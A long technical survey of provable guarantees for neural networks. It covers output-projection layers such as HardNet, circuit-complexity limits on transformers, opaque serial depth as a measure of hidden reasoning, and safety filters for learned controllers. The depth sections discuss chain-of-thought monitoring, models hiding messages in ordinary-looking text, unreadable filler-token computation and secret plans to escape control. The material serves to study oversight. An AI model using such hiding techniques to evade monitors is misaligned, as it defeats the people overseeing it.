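Delaney and colleagues report on networks in the second stage, including a classifier whose output is guaranteed to rise with four of its nine inputs. They tested it on a simulated type of decay left out of the training data. It kept more of the particles with long flights than an unrestricted network did, but the share it kept still dropped for the longest flights. The theorem allows this drop because it compares only events in which the other five inputs are equal, and particles that fly that far also tend to look more like false signals in those inputs.

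### Projecting the output onto an allowed set

Sometimes the requirement is a list of limits that the outputs must satisfy together, and the limits may depend on the input. The HardNet method of Min and Azizan adds a last layer that moves any forbidden output to the edge of the allowed set. For one limit of the form a·y ≤ b, where y is the network's raw output, the layer computes

P(y) = y − (a/‖a‖²) max(0, a·y − b)

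Here ‖a‖² is a·a. Taking the dot product of both sides with a gives a·P(y) = a·y − max(0, a·y − b), which is the smaller of a·y and b. The limit therefore holds for every y, and so for every θ. Min and Azizan give an example with two outputs, where the first must be at least x times the second. For x = 1 and a raw output of (3, 5), a is (−1, 1), b is 0 and a·y is 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and outputs (4, 4).

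For several limits at once, HardNet replaces a/‖a‖² with a matrix that corrects each violated limit without disturbing the others. The proof requires that some output satisfy all the limits and that no limit's coefficients be a combination of the others'. The second condition fails easily. Suppose the network proposes doses of two drugs, with at most 10 mg of each and at most 15 mg together. The coefficients of the limit on the total are the sum of those of the other two. If the network proposes 10 mg of each and the designers apply the HardNet formula anyway, with the standard generalization of its matrix, the result is about 8.3 mg of each, or 16.7 mg in total, which still exceeds the 15 mg limit.

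Zhao and colleagues remove this premise in CAffNet. Their layer takes every small enough subset of the limits, moves the raw output to a point where those limits hold exactly, discards any point that breaks another limit, and keeps the nearest remaining point. The two-drug example has six subsets, and the layer outputs (7.5, 7.5) if it makes no further trained adjustment. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one point always remains if the limits are compatible. However, the number of subsets can reach 2^m − 1 for m limits, which is more than a million for 20 limits and 20 outputs.

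Min and Azizan proved that HardNet's added layer doesn't stop a network from approximating functions that obey the limits, and Zhao and colleagues prove the same for CAffNet. HardNet's layer leaves a permitted target function unchanged, and it can increase the distance between the network's raw output and the target by at most a fixed factor. So if the raw output is close enough to the target, it stays close after the layer is applied. The theorem implies that weights giving a close approximation exist, but not that training will find them.

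Min and Azizan measured the costs on three tasks. HardNet met every constraint in all of them.

| Task | Plain network | HardNet | Time on test set, plain / HardNet | Training time, plain / HardNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit a curve from 50 points, with forbidden regions | error 1.85, enters forbidden regions | error 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.88 ms | 2.2 / 5.6 s |
| Solve optimization problems with 100 variables (a conventional solver reaches −14.28; lower is better) | −27.43, but breaks all 50 equations | −14.10 | 0.32 / 6.69 ms | 78 / 1,344 s |
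| Steer a simulated vehicle past two obstacles (lower cost is better) | cost 422, breaks the safety limits | cost 519 | 0.23 / 2.71 ms | 256 / 370 min |

On the curve-fitting task, HardNet's constraints made the network more accurate because they supplied information about regions without training points. On the steering task, where a lower score is better, guaranteeing the constraints gave a score 23% higher than that of a network that ignored the obstacles, and 8% higher than that of a network trained with penalties, which still broke the limits slightly. HardNet was about 6 to 21 times slower than a plain network at test time, but on the optimization task it was about 177 times faster than the conventional solver.

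Projection can also make training harder. Suppose the raw dose is 4,000 mg, the clipped dose is 10 mg and the right dose is 7 mg. Lowering the raw dose to 3,999 mg doesn't change the output, so the error has a slope of zero and gives the learning rule no direction in which to adjust the weights. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) lists this saturation at the boundary as a weakness of HardNet and proposes a different layer.

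When the limits are not linear, the guarantees are weaker or require more computation. If the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, an optimization program can find its nearest point to each raw output. Min and Azizan call this version HardNet-Cvx, and *ShardNet* (2026) builds on it to train controllers with non-convex constraints. Goertzen, Alim, Min and Azizan (2026) handle general nonlinear limits in *HardNet++* by correcting the output in repeated small steps. They prove that under certain regularity conditions the violation becomes arbitrarily small. This does not guarantee zero violation after a fixed number of steps, so a designer would have to leave a margin for what remains.

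### A response whose sign survives training

In the gene-silencing work of Khodagholi and colleagues, the guarantee comes from a conservation law. Their layer finds its output by solving an equation. A fixed amount M of a protein is either free or bound to target sites:

M = f + x₁σ₁(f) + x₂σ₂(f) + …

Here f is the amount of free protein, x_j is the abundance of site j, and σ_j(f) is the fraction of those sites that have protein bound to them. The only assumptions about σ_j are that it is smooth, starts at 0 and rises with f towards 1. If x₂ increases, the right-hand side becomes too large. Every term rises with f, so f must fall to restore the balance, which leaves less protein bound to the other sites.

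For example, suppose M = 10, σ(f) = f/(5 + f), and there are 10 copies of one site. Then f = 5, and half of the sites are occupied. Adding 12.5 copies of a competitor with the same σ lowers f to 2.5 and the occupied fraction to a third.

Training may change how strongly each site binds. Khodagholi and colleagues replaced the number 5 with a small network whose output is always positive. The result depends only on σ rising with f, so adding competitors lowers the response at every step of training, for any data and any optimizer. Their model was about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same size. Both predicted the strength of silencing poorly. Across ten runs, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.112 for their model and 0.095 for the ordinary network, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

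The guarantee needs a further condition when several pools of protein affect one another. Let J be the matrix whose entries give the effect of each pool's free amount on each pool's balance. When no off-diagonal entry of J is positive, adding competitors never raises any free amount if and only if J has an inverse with no negative entries. The changes in the free amounts equal −J⁻¹ times a list of non-negative numbers, so none of them can be positive if J⁻¹ has no negative entries. If J has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), its inverse has entries of 2/3 and 1/3, and the guarantee holds. If the rows are (1, −2) and (−2, 1), every entry of the inverse is negative, and adding competitors would raise the free amounts.

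Khodagholi and colleagues present the result as holding on any training trajectory. Their argument establishes this for a single pool, the case they trained. For coupled pools the argument seems incomplete, because positive binding constants and rising σ's do not ensure that the inverse stays non-negative. Someone would have to prove that separately for every θ.

Khodagholi and colleagues also identify a case where a related guarantee fails. Drug designers weaken a small RNA's binding to unintended sites to reduce side effects. This directly reduces binding at those sites, but it also frees protein that can bind to other unintended sites. With one pool, the direct reduction is always larger than the indirect increase, as long as binding to the intended target doesn't change. With two pools, free protein may cause more protein to be loaded with the same RNA, and if this feedback is strong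 enough, the modification increases unintended binding overall. In an illustration with made-up constants, this happens once the feedback exceeds 0.47, although the equilibrium exists until 1.11. The researchers cite biological evidence that this feedback doesn't occur in real cells, and any conclusion about a patient depends on that evidence.

A guarantee about the sign of an effect does not guarantee its size. In data from rats, one chemical modification reduced the measured side effects of one RNA by 71% but those of another by only 2.5%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

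### Properties that have no formula

Every proof in this section starts from a formula written in terms of inputs and outputs, such as "f does not fall when x₁ rises" or a·y ≤ b. Nobody has written such a formula for honesty or harmlessness, two properties people want AI systems to have. Delseny and colleagues list "specifiability" among the seven main challenges in certifying machine learning, even though they had vehicles and aircraft in mind, whose requirements are presumably easier to state.

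Honesty may not be a property of inputs and outputs. Suppose two systems are asked whether a pump is on, and both answer that it is off. One represents the pump as off, while the other represents it as on and is trying to mislead the user. The inputs and outputs are identical, so no condition on them can allow one answer and forbid the other. Harmlessness depends on what happens after the output. The same description of a poison could help a doctor treat a patient or help someone commit a murder, and the text of the request may not reveal which.

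Developers could train a second network to score outputs for harm, and add a layer that permits only outputs scoring below 0.1. If they can compute such a layer, every output will score below 0.1, whatever the weights of the first network. But whether a low score means that an output is harmless depends on the second network's weights, which came from training. This guarantee would hold even if the second network gave every output a score of 0, including harmful ones.

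## Limits on what an architecture can compute, whatever it is trained on

An ordinary network's architecture limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it gives an answer. If a task needs a longer sequence, no setting of the weights can make the network do it. AI safety researchers care about this limit because a language model that can't work something out without writing has to write down its reasoning, where people may be able to read it.

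### Circuits and their depth

A *circuit* is a diagram of a calculation. Each of its *gates* applies a simple operation to the values it receives along wires and passes on the result. The wires never form a loop. The circuit's *size* is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the calculation takes with unlimited parallel processors. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions. Doing them one after another gives a depth of 7, but adding the numbers in pairs, then the four sums in pairs, then the last two sums gives a depth of 3.

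A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a method that works for every input length n needs a family of circuits, one for each n. Computer scientists classify problems by how large and deep these circuits must be. In the three classes below, circuit size grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

- AC0 circuits have a depth that stays constant as n grows. They use AND, OR and NOT gates, and an AND or OR gate can have any number of inputs.
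- TC0 circuits also have constant depth, but they can use threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) k of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 circuits have a depth proportional to log n, and each gate has at most two inputs.

A single threshold gate can compute whether a majority of n votes are yes. NC1 circuits can also do this for every n because their depth grows with n, but AC0 circuits can't. Every problem in AC0 is in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is in NC1. Researchers have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0. Most expect TC0 to be smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it.

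### A theorem about every transformer

Most language models are *transformers*, which split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and assign a list of numbers to each position in the text. In each layer, a step called *attention* compares the list at one position with the lists at other positions and averages them, counting more similar lists more heavily. A small network then combines this average with the position's own list. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*.

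*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a log-precision transformer can compute only functions in TC0 in one forward pass. *Log precision* means that for a text of n tokens, the values at each position take up at most c log n bits, for some constant c. This is enough to store the location of another token but not the whole text. Merrill and Sabharwal consider this limit realistic because actual models store their numbers in 16 or 32 bits, however long the text is.

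The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit. A string of c log₂ n bits has only n^c possible values, so a circuit of acceptable size can contain a complete lookup table for any function of it. The table has depth 3, with one level of NOT gates, one level of AND gates that recognize each possible input, and one level of OR gates that produce the output bits. Lookup tables can handle everything in the transformer except sums over all n positions. For those the proof uses threshold gates, which can add n numbers, with rounding, at some constant depth s. One layer of the transformer then needs:

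1. depth 3 to compute the similarity of each pair of positions;
2. depth s to add up the similarities at each position;
3. depth 3 to divide each similarity by that total and multiply the result by the other position's values;
4. depth s to add up the products;
5. depth 3 to combine the sum with the position's own values.

Turning tokens into numbers adds 3 to the depth, so a transformer with L layers needs a depth of 3 + L(9 + 2s). This formula does not contain n, so the depth is constant. The weights determine the entries in the lookup tables but not the tables' size or depth, so the result holds for every θ.

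Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a program with very little memory can construct all these circuits. This matters because an arbitrary family of circuits could have the answers for each n built in, and so solve some problems that no program can. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that the theorem still holds if the number of bits of precision grows as any fixed power of n.

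### What one forward pass probably cannot do

Suppose someone lays five cards in a row and follows a list of n instructions, such as "swap the first and third cards" or "move the last card to the front". Finding the final order means composing n permutations of five objects. A circuit can combine the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then keep combining the results in pairs until one permutation remains. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand instructions and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows as log n, so the problem is in NC1.

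David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, so TC0 circuits that solved it could be used to solve every other problem in NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can find the final order in one forward pass for lists of every length, however much data it is trained on.

The problem is much easier with two cards. Swapping them is the only instruction that changes anything, so their final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, which threshold gates can determine by counting. With five cards, the result also depends on the order of the instructions, and nobody knows how to compute the result by counting.

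Chiang gives another example, using formulas such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Some transformers can check that the brackets in such a formula match, however long it is. But if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer of the kind he studied can always tell in one forward pass whether the formula is true. Merrill and Sabharwal add that transformers also cannot exactly solve systems of linear equations if TC0 does not contain every problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, which is a weaker assumption. If someone proved that TC0 and NC1 were equal, the theorem about transformers would still be true, but it would no longer rule out composing permutations or evaluating formulas.

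### Writing down intermediate steps

After each forward pass, a language model adds a token to the text and runs again on the longer text. A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. In the card problem, the model can write down the new order after each instruction. Each forward pass then has to do only a small part of the work, and the number of steps can grow with the length of the list.

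Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers and T intermediate steps can solve any problem that circuits of size T can solve. Roughly, the model can write down the value of one gate at each step. If T can grow as a power of the input length n, this includes every problem solvable in polynomial time. Li and colleagues also proved that transformers with a constant number of bits per value can solve only problems in AC0 if the number of steps is proportional to log n.

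The theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, so Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. Three of them, including composing permutations, probably require serial computation. On these three, the models without a chain of thought needed a great many layers or failed completely. With a chain of thought, they succeeded once the number of layers passed a small threshold.

A *pause token* is filler, such as "...", that developers add to the input. London and Kanade proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) that log-precision transformers with enough pause tokens can compute exactly the functions in TC0. In their construction, each pause token represents a gate or a wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. The model processes all the pause tokens in parallel, so they add computation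 within each layer but no sequential steps.

Filler tokens, such as pause tokens, can make a model more capable. London and Kanade found that two-layer transformers learned to tell whether a string contained an odd number of 1s when they had pause tokens, but apparently couldn't without them. People reading the pause tokens would learn nothing about how the model did it.

### Counting the steps in a finite network

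The theorems so far are about what happens as n grows without limit. Real models accept texts only up to some maximum length, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that transformers may easily solve the same problems when n is small. To find out how much a particular model can compute before it has to write something, researchers need a specific number of steps.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose such a number, called *opaque serial depth*. (All three work at Google DeepMind, and Rohin Shah is the skeptic about theorems in the debate with Kosoy.) Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation steps that passes through no human-readable intermediate output. Each step is either an operation on two numbers, such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger one, or a function of one number,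 such as ReLU.

Here, a network's depth means the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has size at most polynomial in the number of weights. The size limit excludes a lookup table that stores the answer to every possible input. The user marks some values as readable, normally the input and output tokens, and counts only the steps between them. If a model writes 10,000 readable tokens, the count starts again at each one.

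Finding the smallest possible depth is usually infeasible, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on it. The algorithm starts at a readable value and works back through the operations that produced it, stopping when it reaches another readable value. At each operation, it adds the operation's own depth to the largest depth among its inputs. Adding k numbers counts as log₂ k steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

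Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Steps | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden layer | multiply the input by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply by weights (1), add four products (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply by weights (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
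| Total | | 9 |

The same circuit computes the network for all weights θ, so 9 is always an upper bound on the depth. The true depth is lower for some weights. For example, if they are all 0, the output is always 0 and requires no calculation.

The researchers applied the method to Gemma 3, a family of language models whose weights Google has published. The smallest in their calculation, with about 1 billion weights, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. Sums over long lists make up 124 of this, and simple operations such as multiplying make up the other 45. In the remaining 4 layers, attention covers the whole text of T tokens, and the depth is 151 + 2 log₂ T. Adding 48 steps for the input and output gives

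22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the bound is 4,490 steps. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8 to the bound. The bounds for the larger models are 6,206 for 4 billion weights, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion.

These calculations take several hours by hand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that finds a bound in seconds from a model's code, without trained weights, although its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those found by hand. They used it to argue that *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have lower depth than others. A hypothetical one with 28 layers had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights. This is weak evidence, because the Gemma model has 48 layers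 and they evaluated it on much longer texts. For the later Gemma 4 family, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher bound for a mixture-of-experts model (21,235) than for a larger model of the ordinary kind (13,750).

### Architectures that allow more hidden reasoning

The depth of other architectures can grow much faster. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of the list of numbers at each position, and K the number of hidden reasoning steps.

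| Architecture | Growth of the upper bound | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | L(log T + log D) | the count restarts at every token |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | a hidden state passes from each token to the next |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden states | K × L(log T + log D) | every hidden step is another full forward pass |
| Model with an unreadable memory that it can rewrite | no bound in terms of L, T and D | each stored item can build on earlier ones |

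In hidden-state reasoning, the model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. If the smallest of those Gemma 3 models did this for 1,000 steps and nobody could read the lists, the bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

Some recurrent networks have a much lower depth than the table suggests. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give the example of Mamba in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Mamba normally updates a hidden state one token at a time, but a circuit can combine the updates in pairs, like the instructions for the cards, so the depth grows only with log T. The definition uses the depth of the shallowest circuit, regardless of how engineers run the model.

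### A measure that developers can calculate before training

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wanted a more specific rule for what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the values in question, or considering what training had optimized those values for. Redwood's rule develops the latter idea, and developers can apply it to a planned model. Outputs count as readable if they meet three criteria:

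- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand. This can include code and images as well as text.
- Virtually all the possible outputs got their meaning from that initial training. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens, or in mixtures of tokens, fails this test.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as a different type of data, for example as a code for its hidden states.

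Sheffield and colleagues also allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, and limit circuits to 10²⁶ gates. Their bound for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights is 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's, although both teams treat the model's tokens as readable. Their bound is lower because their gates are more powerful and they searched more thoroughly for a shallow circuit. For example, Gemma's numbers have 16 bits, so two fit into one 32-bit value and a single gate can add four numbers. A layer with 512-token attention then has a depth of 73 instead of 169.

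Because the result depends so much on these choices, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way. For a standard transformer they give the approximation

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. For the same Gemma model, D is 1,152 and the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976.

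Across open models, they found that depth mostly follows the number of layers. No open model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000. Depth grew roughly as the number of weights used per token raised to the power 0.26, so a model with ten times as many such weights would be about 1.8 times as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double every three to four years. Unlike the bounds, this forecast relies on a fitted trend.

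DeepSeek-V4-Pro was unusually deep for its number of layers. About 12,200 of its steps come from repeatedly rescaling tables of 16 numbers, a procedure that uses no trained weights and can't do any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They are more worried about Kimi-K3, whose extra depth comes from a recurrent component.

The architectures of the leading closed models are secret. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI also reported that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but greater depth may have contributed.

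Redwood's measure deliberately ignores ordinary *post-training*, the later training that makes a model better at following instructions or solving problems. If post-training rewards only correct answers and the chain of thought gradually turns into text that nobody can follow, the tokens still meet the three criteria, so the measured depth stays the same. But the longest chain of steps that people can't read may now run through thousands of forward passes.

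Sheffield and colleagues leave legibility out of their measure and recommend measuring it separately, because nobody can predict before training whether a model's chain of thought will stay legible. Including it would also give companies a reason to train the chain of thought to look clean, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. A low score guarantees a limit on the computation between tokens, but only observing the trained model can show whether people can read the tokens.

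### A network whose depth depends on who is reading

In Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, much depends on which values are treated as readable. The model fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token after another. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens to which it assigns high probability.

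Engels and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between revisions. This is 28.6 times the bound for the Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma is based on. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times as high. (The larger figure assumes 48 revisions, while the model normally stops after 12 to 16.)

To find out which assumption was better, they removed most of the information from the lists. The model did just as well on math, science and programming tests when each list kept only the tokens with a probability above 3%. They examined these tokens on 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% were identical or similar to words that ended up at the same position or nearby. A monitor that read the model's output did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4.

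Some of the reasoning still disappears from the final text. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it. The monitor tests also covered several blocks of text, which the model writes in order, so they could have missed a loss of transparency within a single block. Engels and colleagues admit that their case for calling the intermediate states readable is not conclusive.

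Under Redwood's rule, DiffusionGemma has high depth because its lists of numbers never had an established human meaning. Sheffield and colleagues welcome attempts to interpret such lists, but doubt that interpretation can fully replace a readable chain of thought, especially in larger models.

Both figures are correct upper bounds, given their assumptions about what people can read. The 608,016 figure follows from the architecture alone, whereas 23,571 relies on experiments with one set of trained weights. If Google retrained the model, the larger bound would still hold, but someone would have to repeat the experiments before relying on the smaller one.

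### From a limit on depth to a claim about safety

Sheffield and colleagues hope that many dangerous actions, such as secretly planning to escape human control, require long serial reasoning. If so, a model with low opaque serial depth would have to write some of that reasoning down, where a monitor could notice it. The mathematics supports only one part of this argument, the upper limit on how many serial steps the model can take between readable tokens.

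Someone would also have to show that the dangerous plan needs more steps than that. For the largest Gemma 3 model, this means proving that no circuit of reasonable size and depth 11,662 or less could produce the plan. Nobody has come close to proving this for any realistic plan, and complexity theorists haven't even proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1. A model can also do some kinds of harm with little reasoning, such as revealing a password when asked.

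Long tasks can have shallow solutions when the input is short enough. The smallest Gemma 3 model accepts up to 32,768 tokens. Even if every token were an instruction for the cards, combining them in pairs would take only 15 rounds, and the model has 26 layers. Counting steps therefore can't rule out such a method, though the model may not have room for it and training may not find it. Engels and colleagues also cite evidence that recent models are getting better at solving problems without a chain of thought. A bound on depth is compatible with this progress because training can find better uses for the same number of steps.

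Even if a plan does need written steps, the text might not reveal the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can hide messages in ordinary-looking text so that no practical test can detect them. They expect that fine-tuning a model to do this would eventually work. They also cite experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor. Those results are encouraging, but they are evidence about the models tested and don't follow from the architecture.

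A high bound also does not show that a model is reasoning secretly. The bound may be high because of harmless arithmetic, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or because researchers failed to find a shallower circuit. The bounds are most useful when developers are choosing between architectures. Before training anything, developers can calculate that 1,000 steps of hidden-state reasoning would raise the bound about a thousandfold. They could then no longer rely on the model having to write its reasoning down.

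## Safety filters that hold whatever the learned controller does

A safety filter sits between a learned controller and the machine, and either passes on the controller's action or replaces it with a safe one. It uses a model to predict what each action would lead to, so it can allow a car to accelerate at 2 m/s² on an empty road but not just behind a parked truck. A fixed limit on the output, like the 10 mg cap on the dose, would have to allow that acceleration in both places or in neither. Engineers can prove that the whole system is safe even if nobody understands how the controller chooses its actions.

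### A proof that ignores the controller

A filter has to check that the next state is free of accidents and that the system can still avoid accidents from there. A car that is 1 m from a wall and moving at 20 m/s hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash. Engineers therefore look for a set K of accident-free states and a simple *fallback*, such as full braking, that always keeps the system in K. The fallback must do this under every disturbance that the world model allows, such as gusts of wind up to some strength.

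At each step, the filter uses the world model to compute every state that the proposed action could lead to. If all of these states are in K, the filter passes the action on. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system starts in K and is still there after t steps. If the filter passes the next action on, the next state is in K because the filter has just checked this. If the filter uses the fallback, the next state is in K because the fallback never leaves K. So the system is also in K after t + 1 steps, and therefore after any number of steps. Since every state in K is free of accidents, no accident happens.

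This argument holds whether the proposed actions come from a fully trained network, a random number generator, or someone trying to crash the car. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give essentially this proof for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The guarantee therefore also covers training, when the program tries many bad actions. They point out that the filter may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. Engineers can therefore use a model much simpler than the real machine, as long as its predictions include everything the machine can do.

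### A car 42 m from an obstacle

A car is moving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its controller chooses an acceleration every 0.1 s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². A car moving at speed v then needs v²/(2 × 5) meters to stop, so K contains every state in which the gap d is at least that long:

d ≥ v²/10

Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the car stays in K. At 20 m/s it needs a gap of 40 m.

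Suppose the learned controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². In one step the car would travel 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s, and would then need 40.8 m to stop. The filter therefore allows the acceleration only if the gap is at least 42.8 m. At 42 m the filter brakes, even though the car could still stop with 2 m to spare.

If the road is wet, the brakes may deliver only 4 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s then takes 50 m. The filter starts braking 42 m from the obstacle, so even if it keeps braking, the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 42) = 8 m/s. The proof that the car won't hit the obstacle is still correct, but it assumes the brakes can deliver 5 m/s², which they can't on this road.

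If the engineers had assumed 4 m/s² from the start, the filter would have required about 53 m before letting the car accelerate. That would have been safe on the wet road and needlessly cautious on a dry one, but the filter would still have failed on ice.

Designers can also choose how the filter prevents unsafe actions. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action, such as full braking, for the rejected one. *Action projection* picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. At a gap of 42 m, the closest safe action is coasting, because the car would travel 2 m in the next step and then have exactly the 40 m it needs to stop. *Action masking* lets the controller choose only from safe actions. The same proof by induction applies to all three methods.

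### Finding the safe set

For the car, one line of physics gives K. Engineers have developed several ways to find it for other systems.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes an architecture called *Simplex*. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a switch hands control to a simple, well-understood one when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general technique for combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

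Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast program that may contain bugs sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order and has no missing items. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the original list. The final output is always correct, however the first sort was done. A wrongly sorted list can be discarded, but a steering command can't be undone after the car has moved, so a Simplex system for a machine has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. K is the set of states from which the simple controller can recover, so engineers only have to analyze that controller.

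A computer can find K automatically if the world model has a finite number of states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call the resulting filter a *shield*. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither run dry nor overflow. Up to 1 liter flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

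The computation starts with every state that satisfies the safety rules, then repeatedly removes states from which the system might be unable to avoid a removed one:

1. Remove every state in which the tank is empty or full.
2. Remove the states with 1 liter left and a valve that must stay closed for at least another second, because the tank might run dry.
3. Remove the states with 2 liters left and a valve that must stay closed for two more seconds, because one second later the tank might be in a state from step 2.

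The same reasoning applies near the top of the tank. The computation stops when it finds nothing more to remove, and the remaining states form K. With 3 liters left and the valve open, closing the valve might lead to a state from step 3, so the shield forbids it. But the valve can stay open, so this state remains in K. The finished shield allows the valve to close only when the tank holds at least 4 liters, and to open only when it holds at most 93. (Three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters, and the level must stay below 100.)

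Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield interferes no more than necessary. For every action it blocks, there is an environment consistent with the world model where that action could lead to a violation that nothing could later prevent. A more permissive shield would need more knowledge about the tank. The proof does not apply if the tank behaves in a way the model excludes, such as a leak that drains 3 liters a second.

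*Control barrier functions* are designed for quantities that vary continuously. They use a function h of the state that is positive inside K, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car, h = d − v²/10, which is the distance it has to spare. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the designers choose. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It follows that h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves that any sufficiently smooth controller that always meets a condition of this kind keeps the system in the safe set.

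The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so dh/dt = −v − va/5. With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition becomes a ≤ h/4 − 5. The car may accelerate at 2 m/s² if the gap is at least 68 m. At 60 m it may coast or brake but not accelerate, at 42 m it must brake at 4.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it must brake fully. This filter starts braking much earlier than the previous one, but more gently. A larger γ would delay the braking.

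Real systems also face disturbances. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat larger set, so designers need to leave room around K. A filtered system can also get stuck, as *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows. For example, a robot whose destination is behind a wall might drive towards the wall and stop safely in front of it, never reaching the destination.

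### What filters cost

Krasowski and colleagues compared filters on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a drone that flies in a vertical plane. They trained five learning algorithms ten times each. The filtered systems never broke the safety limits, as the proof implied, so the experiments are more informative about how much the filters reduce reward.

Filtered controllers learned about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster, probably in part because they had fewer actions to explore. Unfiltered controllers still broke the limits after their rewards had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement gave a higher average reward than projection or masking. When the researchers also subtracted some reward each time the filter intervened, the filtered controllers outperformed the average unfiltered one. Projection tends to leave the system near the edge of K, where few safe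 actions remain for the next step.

A controller trained with a filter may depend on it. If the learning rule gives a rejected action the reward earned by its safe replacement, training doesn't discourage the controller from proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even penalizing these proposals doesn't guarantee that the controller will stop making them, so the filter has to stay on after training.

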